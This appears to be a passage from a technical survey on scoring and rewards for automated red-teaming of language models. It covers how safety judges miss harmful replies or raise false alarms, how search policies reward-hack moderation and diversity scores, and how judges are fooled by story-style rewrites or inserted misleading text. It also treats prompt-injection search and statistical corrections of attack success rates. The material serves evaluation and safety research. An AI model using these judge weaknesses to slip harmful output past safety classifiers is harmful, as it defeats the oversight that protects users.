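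The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3 but only 5 of the 22 on Llama-2. Fourteen of the 16 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation raised 34 false alarms on Llama-3 and 11 on Llama-2. Nearly all of the 34 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. OpenAI Moderation is given only the reply, not the request, and seems to flag these refusals because they mention a bomb.

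Scoring errors are less likely to change which of two attacks ranks higher when their success rates are far apart. Wan and colleagues also tested a second attack, which succeeded between 66% and 97% of the time depending on the scorer and the chatbot, compared with less than 8% for the first. All eight scorers ranked the second attack higher.

### Why false alarms attract a search and misses hide failures

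Suppose a search can choose between two kinds of input and gets a reward of 1 whenever the scorer flags the reply. The first kind makes the target model fail 30% of the time, and the scorer judges all its replies correctly. The second kind causes a failure only 5% of the time, but the scorer also flags 40% of the acceptable replies. The average reward is 0.30 for the first kind and

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.40 = 0.43$$

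for the second, so the search learns to prefer the second.

| Stage of the search | Replies flagged | Real failures | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, both kinds used equally | 36.5% | 17.5% | 48% |
| End, only the second kind used | 43% | 5% | 12% |

The reward has gone up while real failures have fallen by more than two-thirds. This is reward hacking, which also happened when the search learned to write toxic nonsense for the CREAK classifiers. In this example, reward hacking happens whenever the scorer flags more than about 26% of the acceptable replies to the second kind of input.

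A third kind of input might make the target model fail 60% of the time, but with a scorer that recognises only one in ten of these failures. Its average reward is then 0.06, the lowest of the three. In ten tries, the search has a 54% chance of getting no reward, compared with about 1 in 10,000 if the scorer caught every failure. The search will probably abandon the most productive kind of input after a few trials, and nobody will see the failures it would have found there.

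Misses do less harm if they are spread evenly. If the scorer missed half the failures of every kind, all the rewards for real failures would halve and their order would stay the same. The HarmBench classifier's misses were concentrated on misinformation, so a search rewarded by it would probably neglect fake news.

### Overoptimisation

In overoptimisation, quality first rises and then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising, as Stiennon and colleagues saw in their summarisers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, then used the smaller models to select better replies or to train a language model to write them.

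In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ replies and the smaller reward model picks the one it scores highest. The average gold score of the selected replies, compared with the starting model's, follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

$d$ measures how far the selection has moved the replies away from what the starting model usually writes. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the scorer's errors reduce that rate.

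The reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the formula gives:

| Replies to choose from ($n$) | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A search with these values would get most of its improvement from the first ten replies. Choosing from 60,000 would give a worse result than choosing from ten and take 6,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it accurately predicted the results up to 60,000. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve in this setting.

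Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with $R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so leaving out the learned scorer doesn't prevent the problem.

Random errors can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is a reply's true quality plus random noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A reply that scores 4 points above average will then be, on average, 2 points better than the average reply, and one that scores 8 points above will be 4 points better. Noise accounts for half of the apparent gain, but replies with higher scores are still better on average.

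Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer replies may usually be better in the training data, so the reward model gives high scores to long replies even when they are far too long.

More data and larger reward models both reduced overoptimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping earlier, although this may depend on the settings.

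A red team can't use the formula to decide when to stop its own search. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from experiments that changed the replies directly, so they won't apply to a red team's search, which changes the inputs to another model. The team also can't find the peak of the true reward by watching its own rewards, which keep rising after the true reward has started to fall. In addition, the gold model probably shares some errors with the smaller reward models, and those errors would not show up in the results.

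### How much optimisation the labels support

More labels let a search go further before it overoptimises, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the KL divergence allowed during optimisation (the square of $d$ above), $M$ is the number of human comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible replies, and $p$ is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If $K$ is the smaller term, more optimisation raises the limit. Otherwise, only more comparisons can raise it.

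$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, so a scorer can do no better than pick the best of those. In a normal distribution, the best of $N$ random draws is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above average. With $p = 1$, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, an increase of only 38% for a thousand times as many labels.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, $K$ is close to $\ln n - 1$, so the number of replies worth generating grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. A team that wants to choose from ten times as many replies may need at least ten times as many comparisons.

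The proof assumes that comparing two replies reveals nothing about the quality of a third, which is too pessimistic, since real reward models generalise. Even so, the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experimental results. Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Like Gao's team, they used a large reward model in place of people.

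### Judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests AI judges against human labels on outputs from real searches, covering five kinds of attack on four language models. A trained judge called StrongREJECT flagged replies as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies.

The paper reports that people judged 1,437 of the replies StrongREJECT flagged to be harmful and 5,205 to be harmless. The percentages printed beside these counts are swapped, but the counts are probably right because the paper also reports that replies became rarer as the harm rating rose. If so, StrongREJECT's precision was only 22%. The labellers counted any reply that complied with a harmful request as harmful, even if its instructions would not work, so a stricter definition would have given a lower figure.

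Four other judges then scored a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average they were right less than 60% of the time. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For one judge and one target model, a randomly chosen harmful reply scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The "coin flip" in the title describes the judges' accuracy only on replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This sample excludes plain refusals, which are much easier to judge, so accuracy would be higher across all replies. It also leaves the number of misses unknown. But a search learns mainly from flagged replies, so poor accuracy on them is still a serious problem.

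The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely the judge is to wrongly flag at least one. One of the attacks tried up to 10,000 variations of each request, and such attacks usually count as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. Even if the judge wrongly flags only one in 10,000 harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 such replies is 63%. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack.

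That correction may go too far. If a request has ten flagged replies, each with a 22% chance of being harmful, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 92%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request is likely to misclassify similar ones. Collecting several flagged replies for each request, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends, still makes a real success more likely.

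The researchers also found that replies did not become clearly more harmful as the attacks were optimised, even when a judge's scores guided the attack. People labelled only the flagged replies, so this result suggests overoptimisation but does not establish it. If more replies were flagged while the harmful share of them stayed the same, the search found more real failures.

Using several judges may not help. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One judge was right 59% of the time overall but only 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, the second figure would also be about 59%. Relying on a single judge is no safer. In the guardrail study by Liu and colleagues, one author reviewed 274 suspicious successes credited by an AI judge and found every one wrong. A scorer can therefore agree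 closely with a judge without being correct.

Writing style can also cause judges to miss harmful replies. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 replies in different styles and tested four safety judges on the results. An annotator gave almost all the rewritten replies the same labels as the originals. When the replies read like stories, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% and ShieldGemma's rose from 50% to 70%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful replies but raised more false alarms. Bullet points made little difference.

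There were only 50 harmful replies, so the HarmBench classifier's increase comes from 12 replies. The increase still matters because a search that elicits harmful stories would get too little reward for them.

Eiras and colleagues also added text to the replies to mislead the judges. The harmful content was still there, but WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original replies, missed all 50 harmful replies. An ordinary red-teaming search wouldn't learn to elicit such text, because its reward falls when the judge misses a harmful reply. The danger is greater when developers train the target model against the same scorer, because training can then reward the target for failures that the judge misses.

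### How the three kinds of reward fail

A domain metric makes the same error every time, so a search that finds a false alarm can repeat it indefinitely, as with the malware detector that accepted any code. But the error is usually easy to fix once somebody notices it.

People who rate outputs directly make less predictable errors. If one tired rater gives a harmless reply a high score, the next rater probably won't, so a search can't repeatedly exploit the mistake. Such errors waste effort, as in the noise example above, but they don't consistently steer the search in a wrong direction. If most raters share a misconception, however, a search can exploit it as reliably as a faulty rule.

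A learned reward model is easiest to exploit on outputs unlike any that people rated. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, showed how to find such scoring errors. They started with a language model trained to write replies that people would prefer. At each step, they took its most likely next words and chose mainly the one that the reward model scored lowest. This produced replies that were still good but scored low. They produced bad replies with high scores in the same way, using a model trained on reversed preferences.

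If a red team reverses the sign of the score, the good replies with low scores are false alarms and the bad replies with high scores are misses. Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained the reward model on corrected examples they had generated from only 5% of its training data. On average, this made it less sensitive to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspelling. Two AI models, not people, checked whether the generated replies were good or bad, so some of the apparent errors may have been correct scores.

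AI judges are harder to predict because their scores may depend on style and different judges often make the same mistakes. New instructions may correct an error, but nobody can tell whether they will work just by reading them.

### When success rates can be compared

Scoring errors matter more for comparisons when they affect some models or attacks more than others. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this often happens, and that many published comparisons also have a more basic flaw. They hold that attack success rates can be compared only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

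One published comparison fails the first condition. It reports success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. For each request, the new attack generated 392 replies and used the most promising one, while the older attack generated only one. If a single reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%, so the two rates show little about which attack is better.

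Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending a chatbot each request 50 times with no attack added. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study of the same chatbot had reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that a new attack should at least beat repetition with the same number of attempts.

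Even when the rates are defined in the same way, the test requests can make them invalid. The same earlier study included questions such as how adult content creators manage their online presence, which hardly break any provider's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that an answer would clearly violate the policy for only one of the study's ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

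The scorer can make a comparison invalid too. If the true failure rate is $a$, the measured rate is on average

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{recall} \times a + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1-a),$$

where the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the scorer flags. Suppose two models both fail 50% of the time and the scorer is right about 80% of each model's outputs. For the first model, its recall is 76% and its false-alarm rate 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks considerably less safe, although the models are equally safe and the scorer is equally accurate on both.

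OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged about 7% of the unsuccessful replies from Llama-3 and 2% of those from Llama-2. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a scorer's error rates separately for each target model and each attack.

A team that uses red-teaming only to find examples of failures and fix them doesn't need comparable success rates. False alarms then add some reviewing time, while misses still leave failures undiscovered.

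If a team does know the error rates, it can solve the formula for the true failure rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

This gives 50% for both models in the example. But a search changes the scorer's error rates, so the team has to measure them on outputs from the end of the search. In the earlier example with two kinds of input, the scorer flagged 23% of acceptable replies at the start, when the search used both kinds equally. By the end, it flagged 40% of acceptable replies and 43% of all replies. If the team used the starting false-alarm rate of 23% in the formula, it would estimate a true failure rate of 26%. The final rate of 40% gives the correct figure of 5%.

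## Combining rewards under a limited budget

A red team can combine a rule, an AI judge and human raters in one reward, or use cheap scorers during the search and have people check a sample afterwards. The choice affects which failures the search targets and which scoring errors remain in the final count.

### Averaging and requiring agreement

Suppose a red team wants a chatbot to give false medical advice. One scorer measures whether the reply meets this goal, and another measures how harmful the reply is in general. Both score from 0 to 1. The scores below are invented.

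| Reply | Goal | Harm | Average | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A violent threat | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A slightly misleading claim about a medicine | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Averaging the two scores ranks the threat above the misleading claim, although the threat has nothing to do with medicine. If both scores must reach 0.4, only the misleading claim counts as a failure. Taking the lower score or multiplying the two also ranks the claim first, and either method gives the search more guidance than a yes-or-no reward.

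Requiring two scorers to agree reduces false alarms but misses more failures. Suppose 5% of replies are real failures, and each scorer catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable replies. About 30% of the replies that one scorer flags are real failures. If the scorers' errors are independent, 77% of the replies that both flag are real failures, but they both flag only 64% of the failures.

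Agreement can also be rare. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used three AI judges to check the quality of test instructions for agents that operate a computer. One pair of judges agreed on only 36% of 1,271 evaluations, so all three agreed on at most 36%. The researchers averaged the scores and took the disagreement as a sign that each judge measured something different. It could also mean that some judges were often wrong.

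### A question for each goal and a moderation score

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI used both averaging and multiplication to combine rewards in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They trained a search policy about the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo. A language model wrote the goals and a success criterion for each, such as "gives an address". A program turned each criterion into a yes-or-no question about the target's reply, and the score was the probability that a language model would answer "yes".

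For unsafe content, they averaged this probability with the score $M$ from OpenAI's moderation model:

$$R_{\text{success}} = 0.5 \times P(\text{yes}) + 0.5 \times M.$$

They note that multiplying the two scores instead would change how the search learns. They did use multiplication to combine the success score with the other parts of the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

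$R_{\text{example}}$ rewards similarity to an example attack written for the same goal. The examples differ between goals, so this reward discourages the policy from using the same attack for every goal. It applies only to the first attempt at each goal.

From the second attempt on, $R_{\text{diversity}}$ is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. One version removes the part of each attack's numerical representation that describes its goal, so the comparison mainly measures style. $R_{\text{length}}$ penalises long attacks, because adding arbitrary text is an easy way to make an attack look new. $R_{\text{length}}$ never falls below 0.5, since a factor close to zero would cancel the rest of the reward and make training harder.

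The table shows the results for unsafe content. The moderation column gives the share of attacks that the moderation model counted as successful, and the goal column gives the share that succeeded according to the yes-or-no questions. Higher diversity figures mean more varied attacks.

| Training | Moderation | Goal | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one example in the instructions | 1% | not reported | 0.24 | 0.67 |
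| Moderation score only | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Moderation score and a "curiosity" reward for new attacks | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Question, moderation score and example | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same with the diversity reward | 86% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same with the style version of the diversity reward | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method has a somewhat lower success rate in the moderation column but produces much more varied attacks. Results in the goal column are less encouraging. With the style version, at least 76% of the attacks produced a reply that the moderation model flagged but that didn't meet the goal. Beutel and colleagues found that the policy often optimized for the moderation score and largely ignored the question.

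This earned reward because the two success scores were averaged. A reply with a moderation score of 0.95 and a 2% chance of meeting the goal earns 0.49, about half the maximum, whereas multiplying the scores would give 0.02. Beutel and colleagues had multiplied the other terms so that the policy would keep optimizing all of them, and the same reasoning applies to the two success scores. But early in training, when both scores are low, the product gives almost no reward. A team could start with the average and switch to the product once some replies score well on both.

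The problem didn't arise in the other task, prompt injection, where the attack is an instruction hidden in a web page or a tool's output. The question was the only measure of success in that task. The trained policies succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, up from 2% before training, and overall diversity fell only from 0.23 to about 0.20. However, the same questions were used both to reward the policies and to count their final successes, so the success rates may be too high.

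### Variety as a reward

A diversity score can be wrong too. Attacks from the model trained with the curiosity reward looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite a seemingly high diversity score. *AutoPI* (2026), a later paper on prompt injection, reports that search policies tend to exploit diversity rewards. Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity term when training their general red-teaming model. In some cases the term raised both variety and success on new goals, but it also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed.

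Some newer systems count the kinds of failure they find. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) required its search to find failures in several of six categories. The search found 47 failures across all six categories with this requirement, and 44 in only two categories without it. A count of categories is harder to inflate by rewording an attack, but the search can still miss kinds of failure that aren't on the list.

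### Errors that judges share

Averaging more judges helps only with errors that the judges don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the standard formula for the variance of the average error of $J$ judges:

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one judge's error and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If the correlation is 0.5, five judges are worth only 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

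Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every judge adds two points to any reply that contains medical jargon, their scores can agree perfectly while the average is two points too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't identify such an error, so a team needs an outside check, such as an exact test or human labels.

Experiments show the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models judged a model's answers to mathematics problems, and the average of their judgements was the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. *EvoLM* (2026) found that a single judge trained a better model (69.3%) than any of several ways of combining five judges (66.2–67.7%). The paper's explanation is that the judges used their scales differently, so averaging distorted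 the ranking. The judges had only about 1 to 4 billion parameters, and a panel of equally strong judges might do better.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) weights each judge's score by its confidence and drops cases where the judges disagree. This should reduce random errors in training, but a red team using it would still keep cases where all the judges make the same mistake. It could also lose unusual failures that only one judge detects.

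Combining different kinds of scorer should help more, since a word list and a language model are less likely to share errors. Wei and colleagues use a weighted sum of three scores, which measure listed words, similarity to known failures, and behaviour such as abnormal length. Their evidence for the combination is contradictory. In one table, removing the similarity score lowers detection accuracy from 89% to 76%. In another, adding the similarity score lowers accuracy from 88% to 76%, and a new way of writing attacks then raises it to 89%.

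### Cheap scorers before expensive judges

In a cascade, a cheap scorer rates every output and forwards those with low-confidence scores to an expensive judge. If the scorer costs $c$ per output, the judge costs $C$, and the cascade forwards a share $f$, the average cost per output is $c + fC$. Suppose the scorer costs 0.1 cents and the judge 2 cents. Forwarding 25% of outputs then brings the average to 0.6 cents, 70% less than judging every output. If the cascade forwards 95%, the average is 2 cents and there is no saving.

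*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a cascade that reportedly cut costs by 70–80% while losing less than 2% in accuracy. It also reports that a cheap scorer with near-chance accuracy forwards 90–100% of its cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cascades matched the best language-model judge on seven test sets at 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost. But the cheap and expensive judges tended to err on the same outputs, which limits how many errors the expensive judge can correct.

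Forwarding more cases to a language model doesn't always improve accuracy. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to forward some cases to a language model. Beyond a certain point, forwarding more cases increased the error rate, although the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. The language model presumably misclassified some cases that the probe had classified correctly.

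These results come from fixed sets of outputs, and a search would change which outputs appear. If the cheap scorer can give a high reward without the judge, the search can learn to exploit the scorer's confident mistakes, and the judge will never check them. A red team should therefore send the judge every output that the cheap scorer rates highly, and let the cheap scorer dismiss only those with low scores. This costs more as the search improves, because the judge has to score more outputs. The judge also can't recover failures that the cheap scorer dismisses, so if the cheap scorer drops 10% of real failures, the system's recall can't exceed 90%.

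*GPT-Red* instead uses a filter to check the attack itself. Programs and language models test whether the attack stays within the rules, for example by changing only a web page that a real attacker could control. An invalid attack gets a reward of 0 whatever the target model does, while the reward for a valid one depends on the task. This form of required agreement prevents rewards for attacks that break the rules.

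### People choosing which failures matter

People can also judge importance after the search, which takes far less of their time than scoring every trial. In the image experiment by Sagar and colleagues, people gave 1,000 ratings during training, whereas in the review afterwards a person gives only one to four pieces of feedback to choose which failures the engineers should reduce.

The reviewer sees a map of the changes that the search tried, with example failures for each point. The map separates areas with failures, areas without them, and areas that the search never visited. It turns the search's estimated values into probabilities:

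$$P(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,a_j)}}.$$

Two changes with values of 3 and 1 get probabilities of 88% and 12%. Values of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities, so a probability on the map shows how strongly the search favors one change over the others, not how often the target model fails.

Their example is a self-driving car for a tropical city. Suppose its object detector fails on 20% of drives in snow and 20% of drives in rain. If it rains on 30% of drives and never snows, rain causes failures on 6% of all drives and snow causes none. If the maker later sells the car in Oslo, the map already includes the snow failures, whereas a search that had ignored snow would have to run again.

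This review doesn't measure the scorer's accuracy. Even if the scorer were right only half the time, a reviewer who checked four random failures would find all four real about 6% of the time. Other failures can become more common after retraining, so Sagar and colleagues suggest repeating the search and the review.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged outputs

To measure accuracy, people need to label a larger random sample. Suppose an AI judge scores 100,000 outputs and flags 10,000. People check 200 of the flagged outputs and confirm 150, so the estimated precision is 75%. The 95% margin of error is

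$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} = 0.06,$$

or 6 percentage points. The 10,000 flagged outputs therefore contain about 7,500 real failures, and probably between 6,900 and 8,100. A sample of the highest-scoring outputs wouldn't support this calculation, because the judge may be more accurate on them than on the rest.

The people checking the judge shouldn't see its verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the verdict, which pulls people's labels towards the judge's.

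An audit of flagged outputs doesn't measure how many failures the judge missed. Suppose people also check 200 of the 90,000 unflagged outputs and find 4 failures, or 2%. That suggests another 1,800 failures, for a total of 9,300, of which the judge caught 81%. This estimate is much less precise, because the share of failures among the unflagged outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 5%, or about 700 to 4,500 missed failures. Even if the 200 contained no failures, there could be about 1,350 among the 90,000.

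In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, an AI judge reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. People auditing only the outputs the judge flagged would have had nothing to check.

### Correcting a measured rate

Statisticians call the earlier formula for correcting a measured failure rate the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. They write the true rate as $\theta$, the measured rate as $p$, sensitivity (another name for recall) as $q_1$ and specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate) as $q_0$:

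$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. GPT-5.4 agreed with people's labels on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the corrected rate is $(p - 0.032)/0.840$, where $p$ is the measured rate. A measured rate of 20% stays at 20%. A rate of 5% falls to 2.1%, because false alarms outnumber misses when few pairs are similar, and a rate of 50% rises to 56%, because misses outnumber false alarms when many pairs are similar.

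The corrected rate is only as reliable as the human labels behind it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With a very large number of automated judgements, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}},$$

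where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of acceptable outputs and real failures that people have labelled.

If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a measured failure rate of 50% is corrected to 33%. With 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled acceptable outputs, the margin of error is 10.5 points. Dividing the same 200 labels into 50 failures and 150 acceptable outputs reduces it to 9.4 points, because specificity is the larger source of uncertainty here. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten of each kind first to decide how to divide the rest.

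The correction is unreliable when the judge is weak. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. Too few labels can have a similar effect. In the study of recommenders, one judge's specificity on films was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. For the batch where the judge found no defects, the formula can't give a rate above zero, although people had found 23.

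Lee and colleagues show that the formula works even if the share of failures differs between the labelled sample and the outputs being counted. The formula doesn't account for changes in the judge's error rates, so a red team still needs labels from the end of the search.

### A few human labels and many AI judgements

Another method, PPI++ (a refinement of "prediction-powered inference"), doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives it as

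$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the failure rate that people find in a sample, $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ is the judge's rate on the same sample, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is its rate on a much larger set.

Suppose people find failures in 9% of a random sample, while the judge flags 12% of that sample and 10% of all outputs. The sample seems to contain more failures than usual, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate falls from 9% to 7%. The method sets $\lambda$ to reduce the estimate's variance. If the judge's verdicts correlate weakly with people's labels, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the human one.

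*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes an estimator that replaces each verdict with the fraction of outputs given that verdict that people labeled as failures, then corrects the result using the human labels. In the audit above, each flagged output would count as 0.75 of a failure and each unflagged one as 0.02, which again gives 9,300 failures.

PPI++ needs labels from each target model, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse a judge's error rates across models if those rates don't change. In red-teaming they often change, so labeling a fresh random sample for each target model is usually safer.

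The choice of outputs for people to label matters too. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work on language reward models in which selecting the cases where judges disagreed most did no better than selecting at random. A random sample also makes the rate calculations much simpler.

### What each reward costs

Published costs cover different tasks, so the table gives only a rough comparison. The upkeep figures are based on 1,000 new labels for a learned reward model and 200 for rechecking an AI judge, both at the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

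| | Domain metric | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Checking the tests: Zhong and colleagues discarded 3.4–8.8% of their altered SWE-bench tests | 64,832 comparisons and thousands of hours for the reward model by Stiennon and colleagues | 40 hand-graded transcripts for Gupta and colleagues to compare judges |
| Cost per trial | No price reported | \$0.10–0.70 per pair (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | \$0.01–0.02, including writing the conversation (*Human or Synthetic?*) |
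| Speed | 0.01 seconds, including running AlexNet (Sagar and colleagues) | 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | 0.01 seconds for a small scoring model (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*); 0.15 seconds for a mixed detector (Wei and colleagues) |
| Upkeep | No price reported | \$100–700 for 1,000 new labels | \$20–140 for 200 new labels |

Having people write the attacks costs far more than having them label results. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours on prompt injection for about \$20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model, so each success cost about \$52. Wei and colleagues report \$12.50 per confirmed failure for their automated search, but this covers only computing and model access, not the experts who confirmed the results. The two studies also count different kinds of failure.

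At the table's prices, an AI judge would cost \$1,000 to \$2,000 for 100,000 outputs. A cascade that forwards a quarter of the outputs to the judge would cut that to \$250 to \$500, plus the cost of the cheap scorer. Auditing 200 flagged and 200 unflagged outputs would add \$40 to \$280, so even a team on a small budget could repeat the audit as the search changes.
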